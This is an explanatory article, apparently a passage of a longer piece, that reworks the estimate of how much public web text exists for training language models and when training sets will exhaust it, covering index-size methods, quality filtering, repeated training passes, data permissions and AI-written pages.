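A byte holds about one English letter. The number of pages is the estimated size of Google's index, the list of pages its search engine can return. The page length comes from Common Crawl, which the researchers assume is a fair sample of the indexed web. They count only plain text, since a page's code and formatting make the whole file 10 to 20 times larger.

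| Input | Middle value | 95% interval | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 250 billion | 100 to 1,200 billion | 87% |
| Bytes of text per page | 7,000 | 6,100 to 8,200 | 1% |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 | 12% |

At four bytes per token, an average page of 7,000 bytes has 1,750 tokens, so the stock of 250 billion pages is about 440 trillion tokens.

The published median of 510 trillion tokens is about 70 trillion higher than the product of the middle values because of how the researchers described their uncertainty. They ran a simulation that drew a random value for each input, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The inputs followed log-normal distributions, in which a value below half the median is as likely as one above double the median. The intervals in the table are not balanced this way. Bytes per token could fall by half, from 4 to 2, but rise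 only by a quarter, to 5, and fewer bytes per token means more tokens. A log-normal distribution fitted to the interval from 2 to 5 has its median at √(2 × 5), or about 3.2 bytes, which on its own would raise the total to about 550 trillion. The page count's interval is also lopsided in a way that raises the total. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and refitting every input this way would overshoot 510 trillion, so the lopsided intervals are probably only part of the reason.

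The number of pages accounts for most of the uncertainty, as the last column of the table shows. Each input's share can be calculated because, when independent log-normal inputs are multiplied, the squares of their interval widths on a log scale add up. Knowing the exact number of pages would shrink the interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens to roughly 310 to 830 trillion, while knowing the exact page length would hardly change it. The assumed page length of 7,000 bytes is probably too low for 2024. The average had reached 8,200 bytes by 2021 and was growing by 2% to 4% a year, which would put it at about 8,700 to 9,200 bytes in 2024 and raise the estimated stock by roughly 24% to 32%.

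### Estimating the size of Google's index from word counts

The web doesn't have an exact number of pages. Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation*, a page from a search textbook, points out that websites can generate endless valid pages. Yahoo, for example, would return a page for any made-up address on its site. Google's index is finite, but outsiders still have to estimate its size.

The method comes from *Estimating search engine index size variability* (van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder, 2016). Suppose the word "are" appears on half the pages in a sample collection. If a search engine reports 1 million results for "are", its index should hold about 2 million pages. The researchers repeated this for 28 words, from very common to very rare, and averaged the estimates.

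In tests on collections of known size, the method's estimate was 3.6% too high for English Wikipedia but 126% too high for a collection of New York Times articles. Those articles averaged 837 words, compared with 478 for the reference pages, and a longer document has more chances to contain any given word. The method therefore needs reference pages about as long as the pages in the index.

Villalobos and colleagues used 100 words, with the public dataset RefinedWeb as the reference. The median of the 100 answers was 250 billion pages, and the interval of 100 to 1,200 billion shows how much the words disagreed. It can't show errors that affect every word in the same direction, and there are at least two candidates:

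- The researchers took their result counts from a Google service for programmers, which reported about twice as many results as Google's ordinary search page did for the same words.
- A sample of RefinedWeb pages averaged only about 640 tokens, while the stock formula assumes 1,750 tokens per indexed page. If indexed pages really are that much longer, the method overestimates their number, as it did with the newspaper articles.

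The estimate could instead be too low, because Common Crawl may overrepresent English. About 45% of its pages are in English, but one survey puts English at only 20% of web content. The researchers calculate that, if the survey is right, the web could be up to 2.25 times as large as they estimated.

Outsiders may soon be unable to repeat the measurement. According to Google's documentation, *Custom Search JSON API*, the service that supplied the counts is closed to new customers and will end on 1 January 2027. In *Evolving Programmable Search Engine*, Google asks anyone who needs to search the full web to contact it about another product.

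### Why the index looks flat

Van den Bosch and colleagues searched Google for their chosen words almost every day from March 2006 to January 2015 to estimate the size of its index. Their estimates ranged from about 2 billion to 49 billion pages with no clear trend, although they had expected steady growth. The estimate rose from 1.96 billion in late November 2014 to 45.7 billion six weeks later, and the web can't have changed that much in that time. Of 24 changes Google announced to its search system, 20 coincided with sudden jumps in the estimate.

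Villalobos and colleagues suggest three reasons why Google's index might not grow even though people add pages every day. Old pages disappear, at a rate of 2% to 16% a year according to studies of broken links. Google may also limit the size of its index to control costs. Finally, the estimation methods may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live.

Google's index is limited in size, according to testimony by its vice-president of search, Pandu Nayak, in the US government's antitrust case against the company (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)*, 2023). He said the number of documents in the index had sometimes fallen. Google had a certain amount of storage, and fewer pages fitted because web pages were getting longer and Google was storing more of its own notes about each one. He added that Google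 doesn't necessarily want to index the whole web, because so much of it is spam.

The size of the index therefore reflects Google's storage and judgement more than how much people write. The amount of text could even rise while the page count falls, if the remaining pages are longer. For the same reason, a forecaster who multiplied an old page count by a recent page length would overestimate the stock.

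### Checking the page count

Common Crawl provides a lower bound because its pages can be counted. Its archive contains over 250 billion pages counting repeat visits, which coincidentally matches the estimate for Google's index, but only 75 billion different addresses. At 1,750 tokens each, those addresses hold 131 trillion tokens, in line with the published 130 trillion. Assuming 5 or 2 bytes per token instead gives 105 or 263 trillion, almost exactly the published interval. Nearly all the uncertainty in the Common Crawl estimate therefore comes from converting bytes into tokens.

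A good estimate of the indexed web shouldn't be far below that floor. De Kunder, who helped develop the word method, applies it daily on his website, *The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)*. The site gives "at least 3.98 billion pages" for 15 January 2025, about a nineteenth of the number of addresses in Common Crawl. Some of those addresses no longer work, and the site deliberately subtracts too much for pages that Google and Bing share, but neither explains a gap this large. The site also stopped receiving data from Google that day. Its worked example is wrong too, because if 67.61% of pages contain "the" and Google reports 14.1 billion results, the index should hold about 20.9 billion pages, not the 23.6 billion given.

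The best independent check on the 250 billion figure also comes from the antitrust trial, where Nayak testified that the index held "hundreds of billions of documents". In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for that afternoon, a government lawyer asked him whether it had held about 400 billion in 2020. He replied that he didn't know the specific number, "but maybe". At 1,750 tokens per page, 400 billion pages would hold 700 trillion tokens, well inside the published interval. The count is unconfirmed, but it suggests that the word method, despite its faults, is not wildly wrong.

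Earlier estimates of the web's size mostly relied on the overlap between search engines. Researchers took pages from one engine and checked how many were in another. A large overlap suggested that both engines had found most of the web. Van den Bosch and colleagues list results ranging from 200 million pages in 1997 to 11.5 billion in January 2005. Statisticians who reanalysed a 1998 estimate of 320 million pages got 788 million by changing only the statistical method.

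### Starting from the people who write

Villalobos and colleagues also estimated the stock from the number of internet users. They put the text that people uploaded in 2024 at 180 to 500 trillion tokens and assumed that the average user had always written the same amount. Each earlier year then counts in proportion to the number of people online:

raw stock = text uploaded in 2024 × sum over all years of (users that year ÷ users in 2024)

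The researchers estimate the number of users by multiplying the world's population by the share of people online, which they model as an S-shaped curve that passes 50% in 2016. By this estimate, people produced about half as much text in 2014 as in 2024. The total for all years is roughly ten times the 2024 amount, or 3,100 trillion tokens.

The interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion is almost exactly 10.5 times the 2024 range, so the researchers treat the number of users over time as almost certain. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much each user writes.

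That input is hard to measure. The paper bases its estimate of 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year on figures for large platforms but doesn't show the full calculation. The Facebook figures give an idea of the reasoning. Facebook has about 3 billion users, who each write an average of one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month. That is 190 tokens per user per month, or about 7 trillion tokens a year for all users, which the paper rounds up to 10 trillion. Facebook receives 3.6% of web traffic. If it also holds 3.6% of the text written on the web, people write about 190 to 280 trillion tokens a year there, which is within the paper's range.

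The researchers estimate how much text the whole web holds by dividing each platform's accumulated text by its share of traffic. But people don't write in proportion to the traffic a site gets. They mostly visit Google to search and YouTube to watch. The method gives 3,000 trillion tokens when applied to Facebook and only 140 trillion when applied to Reddit. The paper's figure for Reddit's yearly text is also 75 billion tokens, while the daily posts and comments it lists multiply out to about 5 billion. The researchers expect the platform estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of ten, so their interval for the whole web, whose top is less than three times its bottom, is probably much too narrow.

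The total for the whole web is larger than the one for the indexed web partly because it includes posts on closed platforms such as Facebook and pages that Google has chosen not to index. It also includes text that no longer exists, because the sum never subtracts deleted text. If 5% of all text disappeared every year, nearly a third of the total would have been gone by 2024. However, the population method excludes AI-generated text by design, while a count of Google's index includes any machine-written pages in it.

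Nayak's testimony also allows a rough check of this estimate. He said the web has "trillions" of documents, and two trillion pages of 1,750 tokens each would hold 3,500 trillion tokens. The agreement is partly luck, because his count includes spam but probably excludes most of what people post behind logins.

### Books and scholarly papers

Books and scientific papers would add little to these totals. In the samples that Villalobos and colleagues used to compare tokenizers, a book averaged about 140,000 tokens and a scientific paper about 16,000. A hundred million books would hold about 14 trillion tokens, under 3% of the estimate for the indexed web, and a hundred million papers about 1.6 trillion.

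Curated sources such as books and papers mattered more in the first version of the forecast, from 2022. Villalobos and colleagues then counted only high-quality text and estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, split roughly evenly between curated sources and web pages. The 2024 estimate is far larger mainly because the researchers came to judge much more web text good enough to train on, not because of a new count of the web.

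### How fast the stock grows

Based on several rough indicators, the researchers assume that the indexed web grows by 0% to 10% a year after 2024. Internet traffic grew by 24% in 2016, but most traffic comes from people reading and watching, so they treat 24% as an upper limit. The number of internet users grows by 2% to 4% a year, and the average page gets longer by a similar percentage. If broken links remove up to 16% of pages a year and the index stays the same size, new pages must be replacing the lost ones, which suggests growth of around 10%. Faster growth would require each user to write more every year, but tweets per user stayed roughly constant.

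The population method implies growth near the top of this range, because people uploaded about 300 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 10% of the 3,100 trillion total. However, that figure is for the whole web, and much of the new text may be on closed platforms.

The indexed web would grow from 510 trillion tokens in 2024 to about 900 trillion in 2030 if it grew by 10% a year, and would stay at 510 trillion with no growth. The growth rate matters less for forecasts than the page count does, because the researchers found that training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If the web grew by 20% a year, after ten years it would hold about 2.4 times as much text as it would at 10%, enough to cover one more year of growth in training sets.

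## Working out how much of the text can be used

A developer wouldn't want to train on all 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web, because much of it is junk, but it can train on the good part more than once. Villalobos and colleagues adjust for both. They multiply the raw stock by the share of text worth keeping, then by a factor for what repeated passes add:

effective stock = raw stock × share kept × gain from repetition

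*Will we run out of data? Limits of LLM scaling based on human-generated data* estimates, with 95% confidence, that between 10% and 40% of web text is usable after duplicates are removed. It also estimates that training on the same text more than once multiplies the effective supply by 3 to 5. Applying a usable share of 20% and a multiplier of 3 to the 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web gives 510 × 0.2 × 3 = 306 trillion tokens, close to the paper's published estimate of about 300 trillion.

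### The share worth keeping

The range of 10% to 40% relies mainly on two papers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes filtering Common Crawl down to 5 trillion English tokens. At the time, many developers believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and papers. The RefinedWeb models, trained on web pages alone, beat public models trained on The Pile, which mixes web text with such sources.

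Language detection and a few other steps left 48% of the archive's documents. Quality rules about repetition, length and odd symbols cut that to 23%, and removing copies roughly halved what remained. The quality rules therefore kept about half of the English text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that filtering removes only about 30%, and they don't explain the difference.

*When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a harsher cut on text that had already passed ordinary filters. The researchers used a large model to score each passage by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text (*e* raised to the power of the loss). They then trained small models on the passages with the lowest, middle or highest scores. Training on the middle 50% worked best, improving the small models' perplexity on new web text by 0.97% compared with training on all the passages.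 The middle 30% improved it by 0.80%.

Villalobos and colleagues read Marion and colleagues' paper as describing two cuts. In their reading, ordinary filters keep 20% of a Common Crawl snapshot and a second cut keeps half of that, leaving 10%. But the 20% was a random sample, used because running so many experiments on the whole snapshot wasn't feasible, so it doesn't measure quality. The lower end of the forecast's range appears to come from this misreading. Combining RefinedWeb's half with Marion's half gives 25%, and using the 30% loss instead gives 35%.

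The discarded half of Marion's data had some value too. Their 124-million-parameter models each processed 33 billion tokens, so a model trained on the full set went through it about 4.4 times, while one trained on half went through that half nearly 9 times. The experiment shows that extra passes over the better half helped at least as much as training on the other half. A developer that is short of text and already repeating it might want to use some of the discarded half. With a larger, 1.5-billion-parameter model, even discarding text at random sometimes beat keeping everything, which suggests that part of the small gain was noise.

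Finished datasets suggest a lower share. After near-copies across snapshots are removed, FineWeb holds at most 4 trillion tokens. Common Crawl holds about 130 trillion raw tokens. Roughly 45% of these, or 58 trillion, should be English, so FineWeb kept about 7% of the English tokens. Some of the loss is menus and adverts, which the raw count includes, and some is copies. Villalobos and colleagues apply their share to deduplicated text, but they don't first subtract copies of the same page on different websites. If 7% were right for the whole indexed web, the effective stock would be a little over 100 trillion tokens instead of 306 trillion.

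### Why quality has no agreed measure

Villalobos and colleagues concede that there is no standard measure of data quality. Their working definition is that one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. The definition doesn't specify what the model should perform well at.

Two experiments that used perplexity to select text had nearly opposite results. Marion and colleagues found that the most predictable text was the worst part to keep. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, kept the most predictable quarter of their text, as judged by a model trained on Wikipedia, and their models improved. But Marion and colleagues mostly tested how well a model predicted other pages from the same web snapshot, while Muennighoff and colleagues used 19 language tasks. Training on text that resembles Wikipedia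 could easily help a model with those tasks and still leave it poor at predicting the rest of the web.

Muennighoff and colleagues also found that removing copies didn't improve scores on those tasks, although the RefinedWeb team treated it as essential. Removing them may bring benefits the tasks don't measure, such as less memorisation.

Some newer filters are much stricter. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb, and models trained on it score better on exam questions. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Fang and colleagues that, for the same compute, several passes over filtered text can beat training on a set ten times larger that contains it. This works only with settings that stop the model from memorising the text. The best share to keep therefore depends on how much compute the developer has for each token of text and how well it can train on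 repeated text.

### What a repeated pass is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repeated text by training more than 400 models, the largest with 8.7 billion parameters, on parts of C4. They gave some models only new text and others the same text several times, keeping the total number of tokens the same. A model trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained on one pass over 178 billion tokens.

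With more passes the gap widened. The researchers fitted a formula for the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. If *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of passes after the first, then:

effective tokens = *U* + *U* × 15 × (1 − *e*^(−*R*/15))

The 15 is a constant estimated from the experiments. When *R* is small, each extra pass adds almost *U* tokens. As *R* grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 16 × *U*. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the formula implies no amount of repetition can extract more than this from a dataset.

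| Passes over the text | Gain from repetition, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 42 | 15 |
| no limit | 16 |

Villalobos and colleagues take a maximum gain of between 3 and 15 from this work, then lower the upper end to 5. They argue that a gain of 15 would require a very inefficient training run with far more passes than developers use. This is consistent with the formula, in which a gain of 5 takes between five and six passes and a gain of 15 takes about 42. The cap is also reasonable because Muennighoff and colleagues report that models trained for 44 passes failed, with loss rising partway through training, and that their formula badly underestimates the damage. With their training settings, a gain of 15 was probably out of reach however many passes they used.

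### Disputes over the ceiling

Later work looks for ways to prevent the harm that overtraining on the same text can do. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on only 200 million tokens, with as much compute as they could use. With ordinary settings, either too many passes over the text or too many parameters eventually made the loss rise, because the models were memorising the text.

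Their first remedy was weight decay, a standard technique that makes memorising harder by pulling every parameter towards zero during training. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. With it, performance kept improving as models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination, even with unlimited compute. The ordinary recipe already includes repeated passes, so this gain is in addition to the one from repetition.

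Running several models for every user would take a lot of computation, but Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate eight and kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. The main doubt is scale, because the claim that the gain persists with more text is extrapolated from 200 million tokens, about two millionths of the 102 trillion that the forecast counts as usable.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view of weight decay in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They replaced the ceiling with a penalty that grows as the model overfits, and found that strong weight decay cuts the penalty by about 70%.

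Min found further gains by changing settings that developers usually choose for a single pass. One is batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update to its parameters. With a large batch, a model of 1.5 billion parameters did best after 8 passes over 1 billion tokens. Smaller batches raised the best number of passes to 20. Regrouping the documents into new sequences on every pass, along with two changes to how the model stores its vocabulary, raised it to 32. For a model a tenth of that size, the best number rose from 40 to 240.

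These numbers shouldn't go straight into the effective stock, because later passes add little, so 32 useful passes don't amount to 32 times the text. The passes also take a long time, because small batches require many more updates, which the computers must do one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion distinct tokens could need more than 20 years to get close to its best result.

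The most direct challenge to a fixed ceiling came at the end of September 2026, when *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared each model trained on repeated text with models of the same size trained once on different amounts of new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes for models that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

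At those averages, five passes give a gain of 3, because the first pass counts in full and each of the four repeats counts half. Ten passes give 1 + 9 × ½, or 5.5. The forecast's range of 3 to 5 fits these results well, though the gain depends on the model and isn't a property of the text.

About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare ended with a higher loss than one pass over the same text. A formula with a ceiling can't produce this outcome, because it assumes that extra passes never raise the loss. When every model had the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to about 4 for one of 2 billion. When bigger models got proportionally more text, the best number on web pages stayed near 4. A developer that has already used all the available text would therefore gain less from repetition as its models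 grew.

Researchers still disagree about the direction of some effects. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the value of a repeated token varies with model size and tokens per parameter, but it reports that the value falls as tokens per parameter rise, whereas Chai and Xiong found that it rises. Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to the other paper's method, which infers the value from a fitted formula, so that tiny errors in predicted loss become large errors in value.

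A gain of 3 to 5 is a sensible assumption for ordinary training, though careful settings might push it higher. Kim, Min, and Chai and Xiong trained models of at most about 2 billion parameters, and Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their numbers may understate what a well-tuned run could achieve.

### The effective stock at both ends of the ranges

The table multiplies the raw 510 trillion tokens by each combination of share and gain, in trillions of tokens.

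| Share kept | No repetition | Gain of 3 | Gain of 5 | Gain of 15 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 153 | 255 | 765 |
| 20% | 102 | 306 | 510 | 1,530 |
| 40% | 204 | 612 | 1,020 | 3,060 |

Varying only the share and gain gives an effective stock of 153 to 1,020 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues publish a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, which also has to cover the uncertainty in the raw stock. The effective stock would be 39 trillion tokens with 130 trillion raw tokens and the lowest share and gain, and 4,200 trillion with 2,100 trillion raw tokens and the highest share and gain. All three inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. Treating them as independent log-normal variables whose product is centered on 306 trillion gives a 90% interval of roughly 80 to 1,150 trillion, a little wider than the published one.

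In the same calculation, the raw stock accounts for about 78% of the uncertainty, the share kept for 19%, and the gain from repetition for 3%. The last figure is small because the forecast's range for the gain is narrow. With a range of 2 to 15, the gain would account for about 30%.

The explanation on Epoch AI's website doesn't quite match the paper. Villalobos and colleagues write there that web text raised their 2022 estimate of 10 trillion tokens fivefold, and that repetition raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5. Those factors give 100 to 250 trillion tokens, less than the paper's 300 trillion. The paper's inputs are a better basis for checking the estimate.

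An effective stock of 306 trillion tokens means about 102 trillion distinct tokens that training can use as if there were three times as many. The number of distinct tokens in a training set should therefore be compared with the 102 trillion, and the number of tokens processed with something nearer the 306 trillion.

### Permission to use the text

The forecast counts text as public if people can read it, whether or not the website's owner lets AI developers collect it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found restrictions on a quarter of the most-visited websites. If these removed a quarter of the usable text, the effective stock would fall from 306 to about 230 trillion tokens. The real loss could be smaller if little-known sites seldom restrict crawlers, or larger if the sites with the best text are the most likely to restrict them.

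Because new restrictions don't affect the copies that developers already hold, they mainly slow the growth of the stock, and recent text suffers most.

Publishers want the default to change so that crawlers must ask before copying a page. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* reports that Digital Content Next, which represents publishers, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". Google argues that training on public web pages is fair use in the United States, and that owners who object can opt out through robots.txt. It offers to pay for specialised material that isn't public.

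This disagreement affects the stock of usable text much more than a few more blocked websites would. Under Google's approach, a page with no instructions is available, but under the publishers' approach it is off limits until someone gives permission. Most pages have no instructions addressed to AI developers. If training sets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, losing a quarter of the text would bring the full-use date forward by about four months, and losing nine-tenths would bring it forward by more than two and a half years.

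European privacy law adds a different condition because it protects the people a page describes as well as the page's owner. *Neural Network* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Stephenson Harwood, summarises the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. The board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, opened the draft for comment from 8 July to 30 October 2026.

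The draft would let developers go on scraping, usually on the legal basis of "legitimate interests". Developers relying on this basis must show that they have a clear interest, that scraping is necessary, and that the interest outweighs people's rights. The board gives weight to the scale of collection and to whether a site uses anti-scraping measures, and asks whether a narrower crawl, synthetic data or text with the names replaced would be enough. Sensitive personal data, such as information about health, has no general exemption, so the board expects developers to filter it out before and after collection and delete any they find later. If the final version keeps these terms, Europe's rules will probably filter out some of the text, but far less than a permission-first copyright rule would.

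It is less clear how much these restrictions limit developers in practice. A robots.txt file is only a request, which a crawler can ignore. Reports conflict over whether even Common Crawl respects publishers' blocks. The court cases against Meta and Anthropic show that both companies downloaded books from pirate libraries, so a lack of permission hasn't always stopped developers. Technical blocks are harder to get around, because the website, or a network company that handles its traffic, refuses to send the page. But they first have to recognise the crawler, and a developer might still get the text from someone else who copied it.

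Forecasts are safest when they give permission its own range instead of including it in the adjustment for quality. The upper limit is the full effective stock, which applies to a developer that ignores every restriction or wins every lawsuit. A developer that obeys robots.txt can use somewhat less, and one that needs a licence for everything can use only a small fraction.

### Pages that people didn't write

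The stock is supposed to contain only human-written text, but the page count used to estimate it includes machine-written pages. Automatically generated spam was a problem before chatbots, and filters like RefinedWeb's look for its typical signs, such as keyword lists and repeated boilerplate. Fluent text from a language model has few of those signs.

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year. That is 9% to 25% of the 180 to 500 trillion tokens they think people uploaded that year. Most of the output went to private conversations, not web pages, so these percentages don't measure how much new web text was written by AI.

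Measuring that share means running a detector over a sample of new pages and correcting for its mistakes. If *m* is the share of pages that the detector flags, *t* the share of AI-written pages that it catches, and *f* the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, then the true share is:

AI-written share = (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Estimates of how much new text is AI-written depend heavily on the detector's error rates. If a detector flags 30% of new pages, catches 90% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, then about 29% of new pages are AI-written. If it wrongly flags 15% of human-written pages, because the sample has more formulaic prose than the detector's makers tested it on, the share is only 20%. If it still wrongly flags 5% but catches just 60% of AI-written pages, because people have moved to newer models, the share is about 45%.

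Testers can estimate *f* by running the detector on pages that Common Crawl saved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, since hardly any of those came from a modern chatbot. But newer pages differ in subject and style, so *f* may differ for them. Estimating *t* is harder, since testers have to guess which models people use and how they prompt them. People also use chatbots to draft or polish many of the pages they write, and the estimated percentage of AI-written pages depends heavily on how testers count these.

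Even if AI wrote a large share of new pages, the whole stock would take years to change. If a tenth of the index were replaced every year and half of the new pages were AI-written, about 14% of the index would be AI-written after three years. That would lower the effective stock of human text from 306 to about 265 trillion tokens.

The effect on growth is larger. Google's storage limits the size of its index, so AI-written pages can replace human ones without changing the total. In this example, the human-written part of the index would shrink by about 5% a year, whereas Villalobos and colleagues assume that the stock grows by 0% to 10%.

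Quality filters could reduce the problem or make it worse. Text written by a language model tends to be easy for another language model to predict, so Marion's method, which drops the most predictable passages, would probably remove some of it. Keeping the most predictable quarter, as Muennighoff and colleagues did, would probably increase its share.

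## Forecasting when the text will be fully used

Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2024 that the available text will be fully used in 2028, with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. They compared their estimate of about 300 trillion usable tokens with a projection of how fast training sets grow. The projection is less reliable than the token estimate because it depends on training set sizes, which the leading developers no longer publish.

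### Two ways to project demand

The simpler projection extends the past growth of training sets. The researchers fitted a trend to the dataset sizes of about 80 language models and found growth of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.48. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so training sets grew by a factor of about 2.4 each year, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.0.

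If *S* is the effective stock, *D* the size of the largest training sets today and *g* the growth rate in orders of magnitude, then:

years until full use = log₁₀(*S* / *D*) / *g*

At the start of 2024, the largest training sets held roughly 10 trillion tokens. To reach the stock of 300 trillion, they would have to grow thirtyfold, or by 1.48 orders of magnitude. At 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, this would take about 3.9 years, until around the start of 2028. This calculation assumes the stock stays fixed, but even if it grew by 10% a year, the date would move back by only about half a year.

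The other projection is based on compute. A compute-optimal training set grows with the square root of training compute, and Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The token count should then grow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, each year. Growing from the 13 trillion tokens that the formula gives for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to 300 trillion would also take about 3.9 years.

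Villalobos and colleagues describe the same crossing in terms of compute, saying there is enough text to train a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a level they expect a developer to reach in 2028. By the standard formula, such a model would need about 410 trillion tokens rather than 300 trillion, but the difference moves the date by less than half a year.

They combine the two projections with equal weight. That is a judgement, but it hardly affects the middle of the forecast, because both projections reach 300 trillion at about the same time. The projections were further apart in the 2022 version of the paper, where Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up all web text, whatever its quality, in 2032 based on past growth and in 2040 based on compute.

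The hand calculation also roughly reproduces the published range. It gives early 2026 for the smallest stock in the 90% interval (100 trillion tokens) with the fastest growth, and 2031 for the largest stock (1,000 trillion tokens) with the slowest growth.

Both projections leave out overtraining, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size. To see how far developers might go, the researchers built a simple economic model of an AI company that splits its compute between training and serving customers. Demand rises with the quality of the company's AI model and falls with its price. When customers are very sensitive to price, the company profits most from a small, cheap model that is heavily overtrained. Depending on the assumptions, the most profitable choice ranges from almost no overtraining to about 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

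Training a model at five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters adds about a year's growth in tokens, which brings the forecast date for using all the text forward to 2027. Training at 100 times that ratio multiplies the tokens by ten and brings the date forward to 2025. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 70B was trained at about ten times the compute-optimal ratio.

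### How undisclosed sizes move the date

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Years from the start of 2024 | Full-use date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | start of 2028 |
| Largest sets already at 40 trillion tokens | 2.3 | spring 2026 |
| Growth of 0.48 orders of magnitude a year | 3.1 | early 2027 |
| Growth of 0.27 orders of magnitude a year | 5.5 | mid-2029 |
| Stock of 600 trillion tokens | 4.7 | autumn 2028 |
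| Five times overtraining | 3.0 | start of 2027 |

Doubling the stock of text delays the date by only 0.8 years, because training sets that grow 2.4 times a year double in less than ten months. The long dispute over how much web text is worth keeping therefore affects the date less than one might expect. Doubling the estimate of the starting training set brings the date forward by the same 0.8 years. If outsiders can estimate the size of an undisclosed training set only to within a factor of three, that alone makes the date uncertain by about 1.3 years either way, nearly as much as the published uncertainty in the stock does.

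An error in the starting size can shift the forecast more than the table shows, because it also changes the estimated growth rate. GPT-3's training set held about 0.5 trillion tokens in May 2020. Growth from there to 10 trillion at the start of 2024 is 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, close to the fitted 0.38. If the true figure in 2024 was 40 trillion, growth over the same period was 0.53 a year. With both the starting size and the growth rate corrected, the stock would have run out in late 2025, more than two years before the central forecast.

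Villalobos and colleagues left GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, two of the largest models of their time, out of the fit because OpenAI and Google never published the sizes of their training sets. The two models enter the forecast only as estimates, in its compute-based half.

The omission may have had little effect on the forecast. The fitted trend gives about 5 trillion tokens for the month GPT-4 came out and just under 10 trillion for the month Gemini Ultra did. The standard formula gives 8 trillion for GPT-4, using the later and lower compute estimate, and 13 trillion for Gemini Ultra. Raising the trend line to match would bring the date forward by around half a year, or by about a year and a half if the developers overtrained both models by a factor of five.

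The forecast date also depends on whether dataset sizes include repeated text. In the 2022 version, Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of unique datapoints, so repeated passes don't count. If the 2024 trend uses the same definition, it should be compared with the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens in the stock, which it would reach in the second half of 2026. Developers would then have no new text to add, though they could still train on the same text repeatedly.

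### Why the 2022 forecast came out sooner

The first version of the paper gave a median date of mid-2024 for the full use of high-quality text (books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia, code and the better web pages), with a 90% interval from 2023 to 2025. For all text, the median was 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues replaced these dates with a single one. They accepted far more web text and counted repeated training passes over the same text, which raised their estimate of the usable stock from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. If training datasets grow 2.4 times a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which is about the gap between the old date for high-quality text and the new one.

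The researchers also changed their estimate of how fast demand grows. In 2022 they thought language datasets doubled every 15.8 months, which means growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. If they had kept that rate, the larger stock would have lasted until mid-2030.

The 2022 forecast put the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, which it had trained on 15 trillion tokens. The forecast was about right on the size of training sets but wrong about the limit, because Meta also used kinds of text that the researchers hadn't counted. The 2028 date could be wrong in the same way if developers find ways to use text that today's filters throw away.

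*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review, still gives the older figure of about 10 trillion tokens for the high-quality text on the public internet, and says that models already train on datasets approaching this limit. Several developers have reported training sets two or three times that size. Either the review defines "high-quality" more narrowly than those developers do, or its figure is out of date.

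### Checking the forecast against 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI lists the dataset sizes of language models up to August 2025. The table below compares some of the larger ones with the fitted trend, which begins at 10 trillion tokens at the start of 2024. The token count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the last row comes from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

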